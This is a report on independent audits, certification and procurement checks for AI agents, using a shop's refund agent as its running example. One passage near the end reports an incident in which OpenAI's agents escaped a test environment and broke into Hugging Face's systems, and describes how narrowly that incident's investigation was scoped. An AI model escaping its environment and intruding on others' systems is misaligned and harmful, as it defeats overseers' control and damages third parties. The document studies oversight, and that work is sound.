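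The shop does not need a certificate for the first claim, because one live refund with a matching payment record is enough. For the $200 limit, the AIUC-1 report could save it real work, because an auditor has looked at the settings and a tester has tried to get around them, which is more than most shops could arrange alone. The shop would still have to confirm that its own copy of the agent has the same settings. AIUC warns in its submission, against its own commercial interest, that a provider's certificates do not show that a particular use is properly set up in the buyer's environment, and that certification does not guarantee safety.

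The claim about the failure rate has the least support, though failures would cost the shop money every month. A vendor could hold all four documents without ever having counted the agent's wrong refunds on a random sample. The shop can do that count itself with 299 randomly chosen past requests and about 25 hours of an employee's time. If the agent gets them all right, the shop will have an upper limit on the failure rate, which none of the four schemes requires anyone to establish.

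## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditor

An auditor who finds that the refund agent overpays customers has bad news for the vendor, and in most current schemes the vendor has hired the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no matter of people and money. For the refund agent, it helps to ask about five things separately:

- who chooses the auditor, since a vendor can pass over a firm known for strict reports
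- who pays, and whether next year's contract depends on this year's findings
- who sets the scope, since a vendor can leave out a riskier version of the agent
- who controls the evidence, since a vendor can decide which traces the auditor sees
- who may publish, since an unfavourable report can stay in the vendor's files.

An auditor may be independent in one respect but not in another. If the shop hires and pays the auditor but the vendor selects which traces the auditor sees, the auditor could honestly approve a bad agent.

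### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial Indian state that requires yearly audits of highly polluting plants. The state already had rules to keep auditors honest. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

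The plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably reported some measurements they had not taken.

The trial covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
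- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked some of the plants that had chosen their own auditors. They found 44% of readings over the legal limit, while the auditors had reported only about 16%. At plants with assigned auditors, the trial's estimates imply that about 39% of readings were over the limit and that the auditors reported about 33%. Auditors therefore disclosed roughly a third of violations when plants chose them and roughly six in seven when they were assigned.

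Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when it worked for the central fund, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the new scheme.

The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. A few extreme readings at other plants account for part of that figure, and it falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap those readings.

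The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which one mattered most. The researchers expected the changes to depend on each other. If the fee does not cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor has a reason to invent readings. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will attract customers, whatever the rechecks find. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised.

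Gujarat's regulator later adopted part of the package. Guidelines issued in 2015 require auditors to be assigned at random, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of this kind. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the auditors' work must also be double-checked.

An audit of an AI agent should be easier to recheck than a test of chimney emissions, because a second examiner can review the same saved trace, while smoke changes from day to day. Suppose an auditor records ten wrong refunds as correct. A second examiner who rechecks a random 20% of the cases has about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). If the auditor misrecorded only two, the chance is 36%.

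The threat of punishment may transfer less well to AI agents, because a vendor that fails a voluntary audit mainly loses a badge. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants, so an honest report could seriously harm a plant.

### TRUSTe and adverse selection

Gujarat's plants had to undergo audits, but the vendors of most AI agents can choose whether to seek certification. If less trustworthy vendors are more likely to apply, a certificate can be a bad sign even when nobody has falsified anything.

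*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal, for which they paid up to $7,999 a year, were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with the seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without it (2.5%).

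Adverse selection means that the people most eager to accept an offer are the ones the party making it least wants, as when people who expect to be ill buy the most health insurance. A famous shop gains little from a privacy seal because customers already trust it, while a site that plans to flood its users with advertising gains more from looking respectable. If the seal is easy to get, such sites will be overrepresented among its holders.

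Edelman states the condition for a useful certificate as

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

which means that trustworthy sites must be more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In the data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones held the TRUSTe seal, so a visitor who saw it had reason to trust the site slightly less.

TRUSTe relied largely on sites' descriptions of their own practices and on complaints from users. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything. The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. By Edelman's measure, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This comparison assumes that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

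TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's finding, because the sites left after rejecting 12% of a bad pool can still be bad. A better objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and spyware, so a site could follow every TRUSTe rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answers that visitors treat such seals as a general sign of good conduct. The paper discloses that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

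BBBOnLine, a rival seal provider, examined applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy, though that is too few to rule out chance. The careful checks also created a backlog, and BBBOnLine later closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

The same thing could happen with refund agents. Suppose there are 80 careful vendors and 20 careless ones. Half of the careless vendors apply for a certificate, but only one in ten of the careful vendors does, because most of them already have enough customers. If everyone who applies passes, 8 careful and 10 careless vendors hold certificates, and a shop that insists on a certificate raises its risk of choosing a careless vendor from 20% to 56%. If the test instead passes 95% of careful applicants and 10% of careless ones, the risk falls to about 12%.

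AIUC-1 should resist this better than TRUSTe did, because outside testers attack the agent every quarter. A researcher could check this by following Edelman's method and comparing how often certified and uncertified agents fail the same hidden tests.

### AIUC's five roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents. Each role makes some sense for a young scheme that needs all of them at once, but combining them creates conflicts of interest.

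Edelman observed that TRUSTe earned a fee when it certified a site and nothing when it refused one. A certifier of agents that charges vendors has the same short-term reason to certify them, and AIUC also gains a possible insurance customer. Auditors are a weaker check on AIUC's tests than they would be elsewhere, because AIUC accredits them. AIUC also helps vendors fix gaps before it tests them, so it is partly testing the results of its own advice.

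The argument for letting an insurer certify the agents it covers is that the insurer loses money on bad certificates. If AIUC certifies and insures a careless refund agent, AIUC pays when the agent does damage. TRUSTe had nothing comparable at stake, since it told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications.

The strength of this defence depends on what share of the claims AIUC itself pays. In a hypothetical case, a vendor pays $40,000 for certification and $20,000 for insurance, and its careless agent causes $100,000 in claims. An insurer that bears the whole risk loses $40,000 on this customer. If it passes 80% of both the premiums and the claims to other insurers, as insurers often do, it makes $24,000 and has little reason to refuse the certificate.

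The defence also fails for vendors that buy the certificate without the insurance, and for losses that the policy excludes. A wrong refund of $40 may be too small to claim for, even if it happens 100 times a month. An honest customer whose refund the agent refuses may never claim. The insurer therefore has good reason to look for rare, expensive failures, but much less reason to measure the everyday failure rate. AIUC-1 doesn't require anyone to measure that rate either.

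### Grading independence from 0 to 3

Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, first released in September 2026, replaces the label "independent" with three grades, one each for who controls the auditor, what the auditor's AI tools share with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's tools share with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
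|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review themselves | The same model, instructions and tools | The agent |
| 1 | The same organisation, through a second team | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The vendor or operator |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Nobody afterwards, but the AI provider could invent a record at the start |
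| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component | Nobody, unless the secure hardware fails |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. Suppose the refund agent's vendor pays a respected consultancy (grade 2), which searches the vendor's ordinary logs (grade 1) using the same model that runs the agent (grade 0). The audit gets a 0 because of the shared model. If an auditor won't disclose which model it uses, the protocol allows at most a 1 for shared tools. A named person must also sign the opinion, whatever tools the auditor used.

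Ghanem and Al-Bander compare audit arrangements by multiplying the chance that an audit catches a fault the agent missed by the chance that the auditor reports it. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family would catch and report 8.9% of the faults for which it has records (0.099 × 0.90). An in-house team with different tools and protected records would catch and report 51.6% (0.859 × 0.60). On these figures, a company gains much more by changing its auditor's tools than by hiring an outsider.

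The researchers acknowledge that this conclusion depends on numbers they chose. They assume that an outside firm paid by the company it audits reports 90% of the faults it catches. Gujarat's auditors were also paid by the companies they audited, and they disclosed about a third of violations, although many had probably not measured properly. With a reporting rate of 35%, even an outside firm with excellent tools and protected records would report about 30% of these hardest faults, compared with 77% in the original calculation. Control of the auditor may therefore matter much more than the protocol's figures suggest.

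Taiko Toeda, who reran the calculations from the published code, raised another problem in a comment drafted in October. Ghanem and Al-Bander had argued that adding more reviewers built on the same model soon stops helping. In their model, the chance that all k reviewers miss a fault is

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ,

where γ is the chance of a fault that fools every one of them, and q is each reviewer's chance of missing any other fault. As k grows, the second term vanishes, but γ remains. They estimated γ at 4.6% from Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two.

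Toeda pointed out that γ cannot be determined from how often two reviewers miss the same fault. Some faults may be harder to find than others without any being impossible. A model that assumes this fits the same data, but under it nine reviewers all miss a fault only 0.9% of the time, and adding more reviewers keeps helping. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the point in their revised paper and now call 4.6% the highest value the data allow. Finding out which model is more accurate would require testing panels of three or more reviewers on known faults.

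One outsider has used the protocol so far. Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a company that verifies records, graded Certisyn's own service and gave it a 2 for control and a 2 for evidence. Hillier acknowledged that a self-awarded grade is only a grade 0 claim.

Scope is a separate problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit produces "only well-attested irrelevance". An auditor with three perfect grades could still spend a month testing something unimportant, such as whether the refund agent is polite.

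### The White House Accord

President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary and only "morally binding", though it leaves room for later legislation.

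The accord's audit layer calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks.

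Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour established firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the accord, similarly argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Auditors have a commercial interest in this argument, but undercutting was a real problem in Gujarat, where plants could buy an audit for less than the cost of the measurements and an honest firm could not compete on price.

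Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of audit quality. Independent review resembles Gujarat's rechecks and has good evidence behind it. The evidence for qualifications is weaker, because Gujarat's auditors already had degrees and certificates when they misreported. None of the four proposals would change who chooses and pays the auditor, which is what audit firms' income depends on. Desai also praises the AICPA's joint offer with AIUC, the body that accredits Schellman.

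The accord's board layer offers a partial remedy. It calls for an independent board committee to oversee the auditors' findings and the company's response. If that committee also chose the auditor and set the audit's scope, the managers whose work is being audited would no longer make those decisions, though the company would still pay the auditor.

### The UK's roadmap and toolkit

The British government has concentrated on professionalising third-party AI assurance, the British term for outside checks on AI systems, and published a roadmap for this in September 2025. A year later it released a risk management toolkit for AI in the public sector. The toolkit is for self-assessment, but some of its suggested remedies involve outsiders, such as tests by people "independent from the AI project team".

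Ghanem and Al-Bander object that the toolkit does not say how independent the testers must be. A government department could hire testers who use the same model as its AI system, keep logs that its own staff can rewrite, and still record a lower risk. They propose adding the three grades to the department's risk record, which would cost almost nothing and would help readers judge how much to trust the test.

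Professional auditors do not always check their own tools. Britain's accounting regulator reviewed the six largest audit firms in 2025 and found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. These firms have far more experience and supervision than the new businesses that audit AI agents.

### Public inspectors, accredited firms and random assignment

A government that wanted better audits of agents could employ the auditors itself, rely on accredited private firms, or assign private firms at random.

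| | Public inspector | Accredited private firm | Firm assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The state | The vendor | A draw from an approved list |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or vendors through a levy | The vendor | A common fund |
| Main strength | Can demand records and impose penalties | Skill, and the capacity to grow with demand | Gains no customers by being lenient |
| Main weakness | Too few inspectors | Can lose the customer after a bad report | Needs an organiser, and may know little about the product |

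Gujarat has tried versions of all three. Its High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because public inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution limits, and the regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants. Public inspectors of AI agents would probably also have too much to inspect, especially with vendors that update every two weeks. But the private audits changed the plants' behaviour only because a public body could punish the plants, so a state that hands testing to private auditors still needs to keep the power to impose penalties.

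Accreditation shows that an auditor can do the work, which matters for agents because few people have experience of testing them. It does little about an auditor's fear of losing a customer. Random assignment addresses that fear and has the best evidence of the three, but the evidence comes from auditors who measured smoke and waste water by standard methods. An auditor of agents also has to decide what to test, and a firm that knows medical software may overlook how people cheat on refunds. Whoever assigns the auditors could reduce this problem by drawing only from firms with experience in the vendor's field.

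AIUC could pool vendors' audit fees, assign each vendor an auditor at random, and pay a second firm to repeat a fifth of the tests, all without waiting for a law. There are so few accredited auditors that vendors would often get the firm they would have chosen anyway. AIUC would also still decide which firms were on the list, unless it handed accreditation to an outside body, as ANAB already accredits ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers in the United States.

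## What developers and buyers would need

Even an unbiased auditor would learn little about the refund agent if its vendor had no written rules to test it against and no full record of its payments. Many companies that build agents are poorly prepared for an assessment. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that 25.9% had no explicit criteria for evaluating those products, 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task, and 63% had little confidence that a model update improved the product. The sample is small, but *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) had similar results. Of the teams it studied closely, 75% had no set of test tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons of two versions.

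Those methods can miss overpayments, which customers rarely report.

### Turning the refund policy into rules

The vendor needs a specification before anyone can count failures, and it needs the shop's help to write one, because only the shop knows how it wants refunds handled. Benthall and Clark think the hardest part of building an agent is translating a customer's needs into tests. They add that doing so can make the language model less necessary. Once the shop has written an exact rule for simple returns, an ordinary program can apply it, which leaves less to test.

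Not every rule belongs in a program. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, suggest asking four questions about each one. Can a program observe the event before it happens? Is the rule exact enough for a program to decide? Is there time to intervene? Can someone reconstruct the event afterwards? If the first three answers are yes, a program can enforce the rule while the agent runs. For the refund agent, the results might be:

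| Rule | How to apply it |
|---|---|
| Pay at most $200 per order | The payment program checks the total before each payment |
| Give the true reason for every refusal | A reviewer compares a sample of replies with the order records |
| Treat similar customers alike | A manager reviews doubtful cases, because nobody has an exact definition of "similar" |
| The AI company must not train its models on customers' letters | The vendor chooses a supplier that agrees to this in its contract |

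A crude rule in a program can do harm. Koch and Wellbrock describe a purchasing agent whose program blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one needed in an emergency. A refund program that rejected every new card number would fail customers whose old cards had expired, so it would need a way to pass such cases to an employee.

The vendor also needs a list of the agent's parts and permissions that names who controls each one. This matters most when a vendor builds on another company's platform. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the underlying model, so neither alone can assess the finished agent.

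### Seven facts about each payment

Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum record for every action that changes something outside the agent. For a $40 refund, it could look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity and authority | The refund agent's own key, valid for this shop and for up to $200 per order |
| Policy and decision | Refund policy of 1 November, rule 4: allowed |
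| State before the action | Lamp bought for $40, nothing refunded so far, claim made in time |
| Proposed action | Pay $40 to the card that bought the lamp |
| Result of the check, with any exception | Allowed without an employee's approval |
| Reference in the outside system | The payment service's transaction number |
| Link to the trace | The conversation number, with a digital signature if needed |

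Suppose a shop employee approves a $300 refund and the system records only "approved". The decision may have been right, but if the customer's bank questions it six weeks later, the shop can't tell who approved it or what the order record showed at the time. Koch and Wellbrock call such a case "evidence-poor". They predict that companies with complete records will settle disputes more cheaply, but have not tested this.

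Tabassi and colleagues suggest that logs should also record which alternatives an agent considered and why, but they note that too much detail could overwhelm reviewers. For refunds, the seven facts are probably a better place to start, because an agent's account of its own reasons can be wrong.

### Freezing the version and calibrating the reviewers

The agent must not change during testing, so the vendor should freeze the agent's instructions, tools and permissions as well as its model.

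Reviewers can also change, and this can affect scores more than a change in the agent does. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied 2,611 interviews that a voice-and-video agent conducted and people scored against a set of criteria. Two reviewers' scores for the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. From March to August 2026, the agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations after adjustment for such differences. A change in the mix of reviewers had hidden much of that improvement in the raw scores.

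In a preliminary study of a single agent, measured reliability changed noticeably between recorded updates, so the shop has reason to retest at intervals even if the version number stays the same. Before the trial, two employees should judge the same 50 refunds separately and settle their disagreements.

### Private tests and release rules

The refund vendor can build a private test suite from material it already has. Five teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* built their own, and four used existing test cases, logs or support tickets. Teams typically began with a small set of questions with agreed answers, then added real interactions and had experts review the additions. The vendor should hide part of its suite from the engineers who adjust the agent.

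The vendor and the shop should also decide in advance which results would justify release. The standard should depend on how much the agent may do alone, how sensitive its work is and which tools it has. They could agree on these stages:

1. In the first month, the agent proposes refunds and an employee makes every payment.
2. If it passes the trial, it pays up to $50 per order alone.
3. After three good months, the limit rises to $200.
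4. If a monthly check of 300 random refunds finds five or more wrong, the agent goes back to proposing.

An agent with a 0.5% failure rate would trigger the last rule in about 2% of months, and one with a 3% failure rate would trigger it in about 95%. Setting the number beforehand matters because a team that has spent months on an agent will find reasons to excuse a sixth mistake.

Release rules should cover the people who check the agent as well as the agent itself. *READY or Not* (2026), from the data company Scale AI and two academic institutions, compares different policies for human review, picks the cheapest one that meets a reliability target, and confirms the choice on held-out cases. Two agents with almost the same success rate when working alone needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to meet a 76% target. If a shop handled 10,000 refunds a month and each review took five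 minutes, that difference would be 80 hours of work a month. A 76% target is far too low for refunds, but the shop could use the same procedure with a higher target.

### What assessment costs

Computer time is a modest part of the cost of a single test. Ndzomga puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800 in model fees. Newer models and longer tasks can cost much more. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over a benchmark of programming tasks with images cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three leading models, and developers may need dozens of passes while they build an agent. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) says testing can take 10–15% of what an organisation spends on language models in production, but the figure is second-hand.

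Staff usually cost more than model fees. A vendor that tests an update every two weeks at $800 per test would spend about $21,000 a year on model fees. Half the time of a tester who earns $90,000 a year would cost another $45,000.

Outside assessments vary greatly in length and depth:

- The Australian research institute behind Gradient Institute's *Audit / Assessment* offers a "snapshot" of a system's risks in one to two weeks, based on interviews and documents.
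- Certification under AIUC-1 typically takes four to eight weeks. The audit firm Schellman advises companies with several agents to begin with the riskiest, and to have documented uses, a named owner for each agent and a monitoring process before they start.
- For ISO/IEC 42001, the first stage of the audit lasts one to two days, and the second usually follows 4 to 12 weeks later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

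An outside auditor also needs access to the agent, enough test cases and computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far one of these can replace another in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of a model's internals each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and the auditor's size.

Auditors estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people gained more from extra queries and a larger auditing network than from access to the model's internals. But that access was decisive for catching a developer that reported false answers on the model's behalf. Most of the audited models were tiny, so the exact trade-offs won't carry over to a refund agent. Still, counting wrong refunds is more like estimating group differences than catching false reports, so a vendor that won't reveal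 its model could reasonably offer the auditor more test cases instead.

A company can also restrict an audit so tightly that the auditors learn very little. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

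### What developers publish

Buyers can find little of this evidence in public. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. For 25 of them, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Only four agents had their own system card, a document in which a developer reports a system's tests and risks. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy.

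The gaps extend to basic controls. Ten of the 30 agents showed users detailed traces of their actions. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that acted autonomously had none.

Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not test the agents. Some developers may have good results that they show only to customers, and some may have published more since. The index also leaves out specialised products such as refund agents. The closest match is its group of 13 business platforms, which a vendor could use to build a refund agent. This group had the most missing safety information, with 66% of the entries blank. A shop will therefore probably have to ask for test results, and it has the most power to insist on them before it signs a contract.

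### How the shop could buy the agent

The shop does not need specialists for most of the work. It could proceed in this order:

1. **State the tolerable loss.** If the agent is worth $100,000 a year and 1% of refunds are wrong, at $40 each, mistakes could cost $48,000 a year. The shop might accept half of that, which means a failure rate of 0.5%. It should also count how often its employees get refunds wrong, because an agent that fails less often than they do may be worth having even above that limit.
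2. **Run a trial on its own cases.** The shop writes down what counts as a correct refund, then draws past requests at random. It needs 598 without a failure to support a 0.5% limit, or about 50 hours of checking. At $30 an hour, that costs $1,500. A month of live requests should follow, with an employee making the payments, because past messages cannot show how customers respond to the agent.
3. **Read the scope of any certificate.** Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A scope that says only "the agent" probably doesn't match what the shop will use.
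4. **Limit permissions.** The agent gets its own key, which can read orders and pay up to the agreed limit but cannot edit anything. The shop should be able to cancel the key without calling the vendor.
5. **Agree on what happens later.** The contract should cover updates, traces, liability and exit.

The last step is the easiest to neglect, since nothing has gone wrong yet. Useful terms might be:

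| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Updates | Two weeks' notice of any change to the model, instructions or tools, and a month in which the old version stays available. Urgent security fixes can go in at once, with notice the same day |
| Traces | The full record of each refund within a day, kept for two years, with the right to show it to an auditor |
| Liability | The vendor pays for refunds that break the written rules. The shop pays for losses caused by settings it changed |
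| Exit | The shop may leave without penalty after two failed monthly checks, and takes its records with it |

A small shop may not be able to negotiate all of this with a large vendor, but it can still run the trial and limit the agent's permissions. Those two steps prevent more losses than a liability clause it would have to enforce in court.

### What would make assessment pay

A vendor will pay for an assessment if the benefits exceed the cost. If an outside audit costs $50,000 and each new customer brings $10,000 in profit, the audit must win five customers to pay for itself, which is likely only if buyers ask for it. Zeltser calls customer demand the clearest reason for a vendor to seek AIUC-1. Governments buy enough to create this demand on their own. Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits of leading AI systems before purchase, especially in health and defence, but purchasing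 rules would not affect companies that sell nothing to governments.

**Liability** can give vendors a reason to reduce failures without any certificate. If the refund vendor had to repay every wrong refund, reducing the failure rate from 2% to 0.5% would save it $6,000 a month on this one shop. If the contract capped its liability at its $500 monthly fee, the vendor would save nothing, because even the better agent's mistakes would exceed the cap. Some proposals would instead shield developers from lawsuits if they submit to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

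**Insurance** could reward testing through lower premiums, but not all insurers want to cover AI. Brundage and colleagues report that some are moving to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while others sell special cover for it. Exclusions often need government approval, they add, and they want governments to decide quickly so that companies know which losses they bear themselves. A vendor that learns its insurance doesn't cover wrong payments has a new reason to prevent them.

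**Access to platforms** might be the strongest incentive to certify some agents. Suppose the shop also sells through a large online marketplace, and its agent has to log in to the shop's account there to issue refunds. The marketplace might block automated logins to prevent fraud, or because it sells a competing agent.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, built an economic model of this conflict. In one version the platform decides whether agents may use an account, and in another the user decides. In the third, the platform must admit an agent that a user has authorised and that holds a certificate, but may refuse others. The simulation compares how much the agent's developer invests and how much total benefit is lost relative to the ideal outcome:

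| Who controls access | Developer's investment (ideal: 1.89) | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| The user | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| Depends on a certificate | 1.96 | 9.5% |

Developers hesitate to build for a platform that can shut their agents out at any time. A certificate that guarantees access removes their fear of being shut out. About 2% of certification's gain over platform control comes from lower risk, and nearly all the rest comes from better agents.

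The result depends heavily on the model's use of a single number for investment in both ability and safety. This means a standard that forces a developer to spend more on safety automatically makes its agent more productive, whereas a real developer might spend the money on paperwork. Zhang and Xu chose the other numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to describe a real market. The certificate did better than both alternatives only within a band covering about 17% of the range of strictness they tried. A lenient standard barely reduced risk, and a very strict one discouraged developers from applying.

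### Small vendors and the cost of entry

A $50,000 audit would cost a vendor with $100 million in revenue 0.05% of that revenue, and a startup with $500,000 in revenue 10%. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) consulted on AI accountability, several respondents objected that compulsory certification would protect established companies. Engine, a group that represents startups, called it a "regulatory moat". NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) acknowledges this concern and considers it impractical to require certification for all AI systems.

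The best reply is to scale the assessment to the harm an agent can do:

| What the agent can do | Reasonable assessment |
|---|---|
| Look up orders and draft replies for an employee | A day's trial on past requests |
| Refund up to $200 per order | The 598-case trial, an enforced limit and a monthly sample |
| Refund any amount, or edit orders | An outside audit as well, with expert attacks and a retest before each update |
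| Decide on loans or medical treatment | An independent assessment before use, with the results open to a regulator |

Zhang and Xu recommend a similar scale, with light checks for comparing products, strict checks for payments, and even stricter checks for actions that are irreversible or could hurt other people. Under such a scale, a startup could begin with an agent that only drafts replies and pay for a larger assessment once it had customers.

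The scale has to depend on the agent's actual permissions, because a vendor can describe almost any product as an assistant. It should also depend on how many copies are in use. A fault that costs one shop $2,000 a month would cost 10,000 shops $20 million a month. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they studied relied on three families of models, so one bad model update could affect many small agents at once. A shop could not be expected to test for that, but the companies that supply the models could.

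### Delay

A month's trial also costs the shop about $8,300 if the agent is worth $100,000 a year, because the shop goes without it for that month. An agent that fails on 4% of refunds instead of 0.5% would lose an extra $14,000 a month. If one agent in ten were that bad, and the shop would otherwise take six months to notice, the trial would save $8,400 on average and roughly break even. The shop can lower the trial's cost by letting the agent draft refunds, which saves some work from the first day. A six-month trial would be hard to justify for this agent, though not for one that could lose millions.

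One respondent to the NTIA also warned that licensing could slow the correction of errors in products already on sale. A sensible rule would let a vendor install an urgent fix immediately and lower the agent's payment limit until the tests are finished.

### Ticked boxes and false confidence

A vendor can have a specification and logs that nobody checks. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, reported that an outside company had tested Breeze's defences against intruders, but did not publish the method or results. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements.

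The shop can reduce this problem by asking the vendor to demonstrate its records and controls instead of sending documents about them. It could pick a refund at random and ask for the full record within ten minutes, or cancel the agent's key and see whether payments stop. A vendor can prepare for these tests too, but mostly by making the records and controls work.

False confidence is harder to prevent, because an accurate assessment can cause it. Suppose the shop's old agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, and an employee who reviews every payment catches 80% of the mistakes. That leaves 40 wrong refunds in 10,000. The shop then stops the reviews because it has bought a certified agent that gets only 0.5% wrong. The new agent makes a quarter as many mistakes, but nobody catches any of the 50 it makes in 10,000 refunds, so the shop loses more money on mistakes than before.

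The shop may still be better off, since the reviews took more than 800 hours a month. But before making that choice, it should measure the errors that remain after human review and compare them with the cost of the reviewers' time. A certificate for the agent alone does not show how many people the shop still needs.
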